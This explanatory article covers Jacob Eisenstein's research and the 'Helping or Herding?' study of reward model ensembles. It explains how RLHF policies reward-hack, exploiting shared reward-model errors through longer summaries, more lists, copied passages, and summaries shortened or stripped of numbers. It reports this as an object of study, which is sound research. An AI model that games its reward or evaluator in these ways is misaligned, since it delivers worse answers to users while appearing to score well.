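# Jacob Eisenstein on reward model ensembles and the limits of fixing reward hacking

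## Eisenstein's background and how reward models steer language models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among their answers, but a language model can then score higher by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether using an ensemble of several reward models to score each answer prevents this. They found that ensembles help, especially when each member is built on a separately pretrained model, but that an ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake.

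### Jacob Eisenstein

The paper's lead author, Jacob Eisenstein, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who specializes in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. According to his website, he earned a doctorate from MIT and won a prize for his dissertation on computational models of speech and gesture. He finished his doctorate in 2008, held postdoctoral posts at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois, and began teaching at Georgia Tech in 2012. In June 2019, Thorne (2019) reported in *Tech Moves* that Eisenstein was leaving for Google's AI group in Seattle.

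Much of his work at Georgia Tech was in computational sociolinguistics, which uses computers to study how language varies with social setting. In *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a talk at MIT, he described inferring the social meaning of address terms such as "Ms" and "dude" from text and social networks. *The Social Dynamics of Language Change in Online Networks* (2016), which he co-wrote, tracked new words through the public messages of several million Twitter accounts. Some of those words spread better along densely embedded ties, the kind found in close-knit groups.

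He also wrote a textbook, which MIT Press published in October 2019. In *On Writing a Textbook on Natural Language Processing*, Eisenstein (2021) recalls that the textbook grew out of lecture notes he started because he felt unprepared to teach many of the topics. By 2021 he thought the field's turn to pretraining and prompting called for "a more fundamental rethinking of the book's underlying structure".

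At Google he kept his interest in language variation. His Google Research profile lists *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, a 2023 paper with Jiao Sun, Elizabeth Clark and others about the automatic metrics that grade machine-written text. These metrics often lowered a sentence's grade more when features of another dialect were added than when its meaning was changed. A reward model is also an automatic grader, and it can make the same mistake of responding to surface features instead of content.

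Eisenstein connected these subjects himself in a Stanford talk in January 2024, *A Distributional View of Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (Eisenstein, 2024). He observed that people now want language systems to be robust, explainable, fair and much else, and asked whether the field could get beyond "a wish list of buzzwords" to common principles. He presented three projects, on understanding dialects, on systems explainable by design and on reward models that account for their own uncertainty, and said that all three draw on causality and distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Causality matters here because a feature that merely occurred alongside good answers in the training data may no longer do so when the data change.

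### From preferences to a score

A reward model usually learns from preference pairs: a prompt, two answers to it, and a human rater's choice between them. The rater gives no number, so the training method has to derive scores from choices. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. For a prompt x, answers y1 and y2 and a reward function r, it sets

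p(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters would pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If the rater picked it, the training loss for that pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picked the other one, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, and the pairs it predicts wrongly have the largest effect on the weights.

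The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73 percent as 1.5 and 0.5, so the data don't determine a reward model's zero point, which may vary from prompt to prompt. This is harmless with a single reward model, but in an ensemble the lowest or median score is meaningless if each member has its own zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. It pulls 1.5 and 0.5 toward 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the difference the same and gives all members a common zero point.

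### Best-of-n and its KL bound

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which requires no further training of the language model, or "policy" as this literature calls it. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The policy must therefore generate n answers for every one the user sees.

Even so, best-of-n changes the distribution of answers users get, and researchers measure the change by KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new procedure produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every answer from the new procedure were 20 times as probable as before, the divergence would be about 3 nats. A small divergence is desirable because it suggests the policy keeps most of the abilities it started with.

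For best-of-n there is a short formula. Rank all the answers the policy might give to a prompt by their score, and label each by its percentile u, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives

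log n − (n−1)/n.

Earlier papers took this to be the exact KL divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, of which the reward model prefers one. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the preferred answer rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit and gives 3.17 nats when n = 64. It overestimates the divergence because a common answer covers a wide band of percentiles, and moving within that band does not change the answer. When every individual answer is very improbable, as with long free-form text, and n is not too large, the formula is nearly exact.

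Beirami and colleagues also showed that the win rate, the share of prompts on which the new answer beats one from the starting policy, is at most n/(n+1). This is easy to see when the reward model is also the judge, because the n candidates and the one rival come from the same policy, so each of the n+1 answers is equally likely to be the best.

| n | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound on win rate |
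|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Most of the possible gain in win rate thus comes within a few nats. But a high win rate according to the reward model is meaningful only to the extent that the reward model is accurate.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The other main use of a reward model changes the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training begins from a starting policy that has already learned from example answers, and it aims to maximize

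expected reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Lowering λ lets the policy move further and gain more reward.

This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ). If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2 points, the ideal policy favors the higher-scoring one by about 7 to 1 at λ = 1. With a weaker penalty the odds grow quickly, to about 55 to 1 at λ = 0.5 and nearly 500 million to 1 at λ = 0.1. The odds are the same whether the 2 points reflect a better answer or a mistake in the reward model.

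### Why a fixed scorer invites reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. Researchers also call it reward gaming or over-optimization. It requires no intent, because choosing the answer with the highest score is enough to find answers that the reward model overrates.

If a reward model is sound except that it wildly overrates one answer in a hundred, a single random answer has a 1 percent chance of being overrated. Among 64 answers, the chance that at least one is overrated rises to 47 percent, and whenever that happens the reward model picks an overrated answer as the best. Its average accuracy on random answers has not changed, but nearly half of the answers delivered are now mistakes. RLHF can make this worse, because it can raise the probability of overrated answers that the starting policy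 almost never wrote.

Distribution shift makes this worse. The reward model learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, and as training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the ones in those pairs. Reward models that do equally well on familiar answers can then disagree on the new ones, an effect called underspecification, and ensembles rely on this disagreement.

The KL penalty limits the damage because a policy that stays close to its starting point has less room to exploit the reward model's errors, but it does not correct those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the starting policy may itself produce answers unlike the reward model's training data. In their dialogue experiments, raters compared answers written by a language model with 52 billion parameters, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Staying close to the starting policy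 therefore does not guarantee answers that the reward model scores accurately. The penalty also holds back real improvements along with spurious ones, so Eisenstein and colleagues treat better reward models as a complement to it.

### The proxy rises while quality falls

Researchers had seen over-optimization many times before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it takes a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold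 score.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves described the gold score:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial gain and β is the rate at which over-optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The authors chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more preference data both improved gold scores. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, which surprised the authors because they had thought it might over-optimize faster.

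Ordinary noise cannot explain the gold score's fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, and that the gold score and the error both have bell-shaped distributions. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for error, and the share of any proxy gain that is real equals the gold score's variance divided by the proxy score's variance. If the gold score and the error have equal variances, half of every gain is real. Under these assumptions, the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must either have a different distribution or depend on the answers more systematically.

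They found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing the two.

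The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much additional preference data helps. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach. That score grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40 percent over that 500-fold increase. A plain log M curve fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but on either curve each additional comparison helps less than the one before.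 Their theory also implies that the amount of KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows only with log M.

All of these experiments used a model as the final judge of quality. Work with human preferences has a further difficulty, which Eisenstein and colleagues saw in a 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic. Bai's group split its human preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half, using one for RLHF and the other to check the results. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The base models for both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so the reward models may have shared some errors, in which case the gap understates the reward hacking.

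## Why equally accurate reward models disagree, and what ensembles gain

An ensemble of equally accurate reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. When they do, an answer that exploits one model's error will usually get ordinary scores from the others.

### Underspecification

Eisenstein had studied such differences between models before he turned to reward models. He co-authored *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. This is a problem when those models rely on different features of the data, because they then behave differently on new kinds of data.

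Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained on those pictures would probably learn the same fault. With underspecification, the fault varies between training runs, even when they differ only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Averaging several models can cancel only the faults that differ among them.

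D'Amour and colleagues showed the effect in language models by pretraining BERT, a Google language model, five times with different seeds. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They then finetuned each model 20 times on a standard task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on harder tests, with misspellings or meaningless added phrases, and the pretraining seed systematically affected the scores on many of these tests.

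Eisenstein also co-wrote a follow-up, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which released 25 BERT models that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Other researchers can use these models to run the same kind of experiment. With a single pretrained model, they can't tell whether a result comes from the training method or from chance in one training run.

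Reward models seemed a natural place to apply the idea, because an earlier attempt to use ensembles there had disappointed. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and finetuned the copies on different random halves of a set of human comparisons between summaries. They hoped that disagreement among the copies would show which comparisons were most worth paying people to label. But a reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way was no more accurate than one trained on the same number chosen at random.

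To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained further ensembles on labels generated by another reward model, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's actual error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13 percent of the variation in error. They suspected that ensemble members built from one pretrained model stay too similar, and suggested pretraining several. Irving told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that the result was "a bit confounded by starting with the same model", but he wasn't confident that this was the only cause.

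### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion by pretraining T5, another Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. No run got through the whole collection, so each model learned from different text of the same kind.

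They then finetuned every pretrained model five times for each task, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built ensembles of five. A finetune ensemble uses five reward models from the same pretrained model, while a pretrain ensemble uses one from each of the five pretrained models. Comparing the two isolates the effect of separate pretraining.

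There were three tasks:

- **TL;DR.** The policy summarizes Reddit posts. The reward models learned from human comparisons between summaries.
- **Helpfulness.** The policy writes the next reply in a conversation between a person and a digital assistant. The reward models learned from half of a set of 44,000 human comparisons, and the other half went to training the policy.
- **XSum/NLI.** The policy summarizes news articles and should state only what the article supports. The reward models learned from examples labeled for whether one text follows from another, so they score each summary by itself and need no preference pairs.

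Human judges would have been too expensive for so many policies, so the researchers used two larger models instead. One, T5-XXL, was more accurate than any of the smaller reward models, at 79.5% on held-out TL;DR pairs against an average of 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. But it was finetuned on the same data as the smaller models, so it might share their mistakes.

The second evaluator was therefore a large version of PaLM 2 that had not been trained on the preference data. The researchers prompted it to choose between an answer from the new policy and one from the starting policy. Because such models can favor whichever answer comes first, they ran each comparison eight times in each order and took the majority vote.

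### How far the reward models disagree

On familiar data, the 25 reward models for a task performed almost equally well. On TL;DR, their accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point at every size. Their differences became clear in best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The table shows the average score a reward model gave the summary it picked from 64, and the average score other models of the same size gave that summary.

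| Reward model size | Held-out accuracy | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The 3-billion-parameter reward models gave a random summary an average score of 0.67. The summary chosen using one of these models scored 2.21 points higher by that model's own scoring, but only 1.68 points higher when scored by models with different pretraining, a gain about a quarter smaller. Models with the same pretraining showed nearly nine tenths of the original gain, evidently because they had inherited some of the same errors. Larger models did not close the gap.

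The models also often disagreed about which of the same 16 summaries was best. Two 3-billion-parameter models picked the same summary 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57% of the time if they came from the same one, compared with 6% by chance. Some of this disagreement is harmless because two good summaries may be almost tied, so the difference in scores is better evidence of error.

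RLHF, which trains the policy to raise its reward score, increased the disagreement. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak and the two models came from different pretraining runs. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier workshop paper by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023), had made the general point that even best-of-n favors answers on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

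Pretraining has a similar influence on newer models. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings, then had them score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about love and relationships. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to even out the two. Llama and Gemma differ in much more than a seed, so this is evidence that pretraining matters in general, but it does little to show how much variety a new seed alone would bring to a modern model.

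Accuracy is also an incomplete measure because it records only which of two answers scores higher, while RLHF also depends on how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model that scored good answers only slightly higher than bad ones trained a worse policy than less accurate models did.

### Combining the scores

The five scores need a common zero point before an ensemble can combine them, and preference training alone does not provide one. If one member's zero point is far below the others', it will always give the lowest score, so an ensemble that takes the minimum will use only that member's scores. The mean is safer here because a member's zero point shifts every answer to a prompt equally and does not change their ranking.

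Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the zero point with the penalty on squared sums described earlier. Training should maximize

average of log p(preferred answer wins) − η · average of (r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and η is 0.01. Their paper prints a plus sign before the penalty. That must be a slip, because maximizing the printed formula would push the sums away from zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty by researchers at ETH Zurich, adds the same term to a loss that it minimizes, which is equivalent to subtracting it here. It describes the step as crucial and often overlooked, because stray constants would otherwise look like disagreement.

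The paper tests four ways of turning the members' scores into one:

- the mean
- the median, or middle score
- the minimum
- the mean minus the standard deviation, which marks an answer down when members disagree about it

Suppose five reward models score an answer 2.0, −0.5, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.5, so the first badly overrates an answer that the other four rate as slightly poor. The mean is 0.0, the median −0.5, the minimum −0.6, and the mean minus the standard deviation about −1.0. If a rival answer gets 0.3 from all five models, the overrated answer wins under the first model alone, but the rival wins under all four ways of combining the scores. If the rival gets −0.2 from all five, the overrated answer wins under the mean, but the rival still wins under the other three.

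Taking the minimum score is cautious, but one member's mistake can then give a good answer a low score. If four members give a good answer 1.0 and the fifth wrongly gives it −2.0, the median is still 1.0 but the minimum is −2.0.

How much averaging can gain depends on how closely the members' errors are related. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this. If each of J members has error variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

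σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the errors are independent, an ensemble of five members has 20 percent of the variance of a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it has 68 percent, and a thousand members would still leave 60 percent. Replacing similar members with less similar ones can therefore help more than adding members, which is the argument for pretraining members separately.

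In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, an ensemble of four was worth only about 1.5 independent models. This estimate may be too low, because they had to measure errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores looks just like an error shared by all four members.

### Gains in best-of-n

Both kinds of ensemble beat the average single reward model at every size. The table gives win rates according to T5-XXL, for ensembles that average their members' scores. The policy chose from 64 answers on TL;DR and from 32 on Helpfulness.

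| Task and reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR with the largest reward models, the pretrain ensemble cut the share of summaries that failed to beat the starting policy's from 14.7% to 10%. Separate pretraining accounted for more than half of that improvement. On Helpfulness, a finetune ensemble gained 2.6 points, and separate pretraining added only 1.1 more. This fits the pattern of disagreement, since among the 3-billion-parameter Helpfulness models, finetuning seeds explained more of the gap in scores than pretraining seeds did.

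PaLM 2, the evaluator that had not seen the preference data, broadly confirmed the ranking for the 3-billion-parameter models. Single models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles significantly beat finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference was not significant on Helpfulness.

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. For the largest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the win rate ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest models. Afrin and Shihab also found no rule that clearly beat the mean when they used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school math problems. Using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single models. However, the policy solved so few problems that the test could not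 detect small differences between rules.

Whether an ensemble is worth the compute depends on which single model could be used instead. On TL;DR, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models reached 85.0%, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model at 85.3%. The five have 3.85 billion parameters between them, so running them takes no less compute. On Helpfulness, the same kind of ensemble did better than the single large model, 79.2% against 77.9%. Five of the smallest models fell 7 points short of one 770-million-parameter model on TL;DR.

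Pretraining is the larger obstacle. Sellam and colleagues estimated that each of their BERT models, which are small by current standards, took 1,728 hours of computing on Google's AI chips. Irving told Filan that DeepMind had only one copy of Chinchilla, its model with 70 billion parameters, because training it had taken months. A finetune ensemble needs only one pretraining run, since all its members start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so that others could build pretrain ensembles without repeating the pretraining.

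### Gains and reversals in RLHF

RLHF is a harder test because it moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The researchers trained separate policies with different values of λ, the weight of the KL penalty. If the reward model were sound, T5-XXL's score should keep rising as λ shrinks.

| Task and reward model size | λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
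|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 220M | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| TL;DR, 220M | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
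| | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, scores eventually fell in every setup as the penalty λ weakened. On Helpfulness, the single model's policy collapsed between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.025, and the finetune ensemble's collapsed soon after. The pretrain ensemble's policy improved for one step longer, then lost about half a point. On TL;DR, the policy trained with the single 220-million-parameter model scored −0.97 under the strongest penalty tested, λ = 0.5, and −1.78 at λ = 0.01, so pursuing the reward harder made the summaries worse.

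Larger reward models delay the reversal. At 770 million parameters on TL;DR, scores for the single model and the finetune ensemble fall at the last step, while those for the pretrain ensemble still rise. At 3 billion, none of the three falls on TL;DR, and only the single model falls on Helpfulness, from 2.32 to 2.25 at the smallest λ. Scores might also have fallen for policies trained with even smaller penalties.

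Comparing rows with the same λ is inexact, because two reward models can move the policy by different amounts under the same penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also plotted the score against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy had moved. Pretrain ensembles scored better at a given KL divergence on both preference tasks.

RLHF win rates, as judged by PaLM 2, fell at high KL divergence in cases where T5-XXL's scores had shown less of a problem. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and it apparently overrated some of the same answers.

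Ensembles helped least on XSum/NLI, where they improved only slightly on single models and separate pretraining made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the task rewarding only factual consistency, which all the policies achieved in the same easy way, by writing very short summaries.

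## Errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares

The very short summaries in the factuality experiment were one of five patterns that ensembles failed to prevent. Eisenstein and colleagues identified these patterns by comparing the answers that policies produced during RLHF with the starting policy's answers and with the preference data. For each pattern, they trained one policy on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models, and other policies on the scores of individual members of that ensemble.

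| Task | Change during RLHF with the ensemble | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers containing a list rise to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| TL;DR | Summaries double in length | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
| TL;DR | The longest passage copied from the post doubles | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries quickly become shorter | No preference pairs |
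| XSum/NLI | Numbers become rarer | No preference pairs |

Policies trained with single members drifted in the same directions, though not always as far. Lists reached about 50% for only three of these five policies, but they reached that level for the ensemble's policy too.

### How a faint preference becomes a strong habit

With a weak KL penalty, RLHF greatly magnifies small differences in score. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the Helpfulness test with the penalty's weight, λ, set to 0.05. Suppose 8% of the starting policy's answers contain a list and the reward models give lists a bonus of 0.12 points. The odds of a list under RLHF's ideal policy would then be e^(0.12/0.05), or about 11, times as high, and 49% of answers would contain one.

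A bonus of 0.12 corresponds to raters who prefer the answer with a list in 53% of otherwise equal pairs. If lists appear independently in the two answers of a pair, 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones would contain a list. Both figures round to the 8% that the researchers found, so a preference too small to notice in the data could explain the whole effect.

Length adds a second problem, because the policy moves outside the range of lengths that the data cover. Raters who compare two summaries of similar length may mildly favor the longer one because it includes another useful detail. A reward model can learn from such pairs that longer is better, but few of the pairs show when a summary becomes too long. Since all members of the ensemble learn from the same pairs, they can all extend this trend to summaries that are too long.

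### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose five reward models give a bad answer scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, and all of them give a good answer 1.5. The bad answer's mean and median are 2.0, its minimum is 1.9, and its mean minus the standard deviation is about 1.94. All four ways of combining the scores therefore rank the bad answer above the good one. Each can discount a score that stands out from the others, but no score stands out here.

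Afrin and Shihab proved that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so a cleverer rule for combining the scores would not help. Five scores near 2.0 could come from an answer worth 2.0, or from an answer worth 0.5 that every model overrates by 1.5. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a checkable solution.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members reflects only the errors they don't share, so the members can largely agree and still be badly wrong. Good evidence from outside the ensemble is also hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two separate reward models as stand-ins for true quality, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

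Disagreement between reward models is more useful close to the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary, where a small difference between models can change which answer wins. Far from the training examples, ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty. RLHF can push a policy into regions where all the reward models confidently make the same wrong extrapolation.

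The researchers therefore recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data, such as a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty typically grows as inputs get further from its training examples. It could flag a summary twice as long as any in the data even if five reward models agreed on its score. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test such a method. One drawback is that an unfamiliar answer may be a good one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also warns that all members of an ensemble may make the same errors on unfamiliar answers, and proposes a different way of regularizing the policy.

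### How harmful the five hacks are

The paper shows that answers moved far from the preference data, but no human raters judged whether they had become worse. The missing numbers are the clearest loss, since a news summary that omits the size of a fine or the number of people injured gives the reader less information. Copying is a smaller loss, because a copied passage may be accurate but is hardly condensed. Doubling the length partly defeats the purpose of a summary, although some readers might welcome part of the extra length. Lists are the weakest evidence that answers got worse, because a person who asks for book recommendations may prefer a list, and the count of lists does not separate such requests from questions that need only a sentence.

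On TL;DR, the T5-XXL evaluator gave the ensemble's summaries their best score at λ = 0.01, the same setting in which the researchers measured the changes in length and copying. The summaries may really have been better, or T5-XXL may have shared the reward models' bias.

The two factuality hacks have a different cause. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so even a perfect judge of factual consistency might reward it. An ensemble of factuality models cannot correct that.

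The experiment also tested only a narrow kind of diversity. Every member used the T5 architecture, was pretrained on samples of the same web text and was finetuned on the same examples. Mixing architectures, pretraining collections or groups of raters might remove some shared errors. The paper also reports the hacks only for ensembles that average their members' scores. A more cautious rule for combining scores might have reduced the overuse of lists, the hack on which policies trained against individual members differed most clearly.

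### A more favorable verdict

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) came out two months before *Helping or Herding?* and reported that ensembles could practically eliminate overoptimization. The study, published at ICLR 2024, used the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment.

The researchers used a starting policy with 1.4 billion parameters to generate two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and labeled the better answer using scores from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the finetuning seed, and optimized the policy against the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of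 the variance.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Compared with the average single model, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined with either of the two cautious rules, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy.

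In RLHF without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its policy performed markedly worse.

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference from Eisenstein's results. In Coste's experiment the gold model defines quality, so if it favors long answers, long answers count as good and no hack appears. The flipped labels were random, so they contained no consistent pattern for every member to learn, and ensembles are good at averaging out that kind of error. The training pairs also came from the starting policy, so the reward models began by scoring familiar kinds of answers.

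Training length matters too. Coste and colleagues ran most policies for 3,000 steps and tracked the gold score along the way, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. Steps in the two setups are not exactly equivalent, but a policy stopped early may not yet have learned to produce the answers its reward model overrates most, even if its KL divergence is already high.

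The type of ensemble cannot explain why Coste and colleagues got the better result, because they used only finetune ensembles, the weaker kind in most of Eisenstein's tests. They therefore could not test what separate pretraining adds or which errors remain after it.

The theory fits both sets of results. When reward models are drawn from a distribution, such as separate training runs, their average approaches the distribution's average as their number grows, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate for this convergence. If the typical run overrates long answers, a very large ensemble will overrate them too.

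### Merged, pessimistic and updated reward models

Running five reward models takes more compute than running one, so researchers soon looked for versions that need less. WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and others introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several finetuned reward models into one. LoRA ensembles keep separate members but train only a small set of added weights for each. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both approaches had varied only the finetuning. They can reduce variance between members, but they cannot remove errors that come from a common base model.

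The same limit applies to a merged model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy parts of one finetuned model into eight "experts", train them together on preference data and merge them into one reward model. In RLHF tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions that used four or six experts at a time generally had higher gold scores than WARM or ensembles of four reward models. Their gold scores still fell after peaking, though they stayed well above those of an ordinary reward model.

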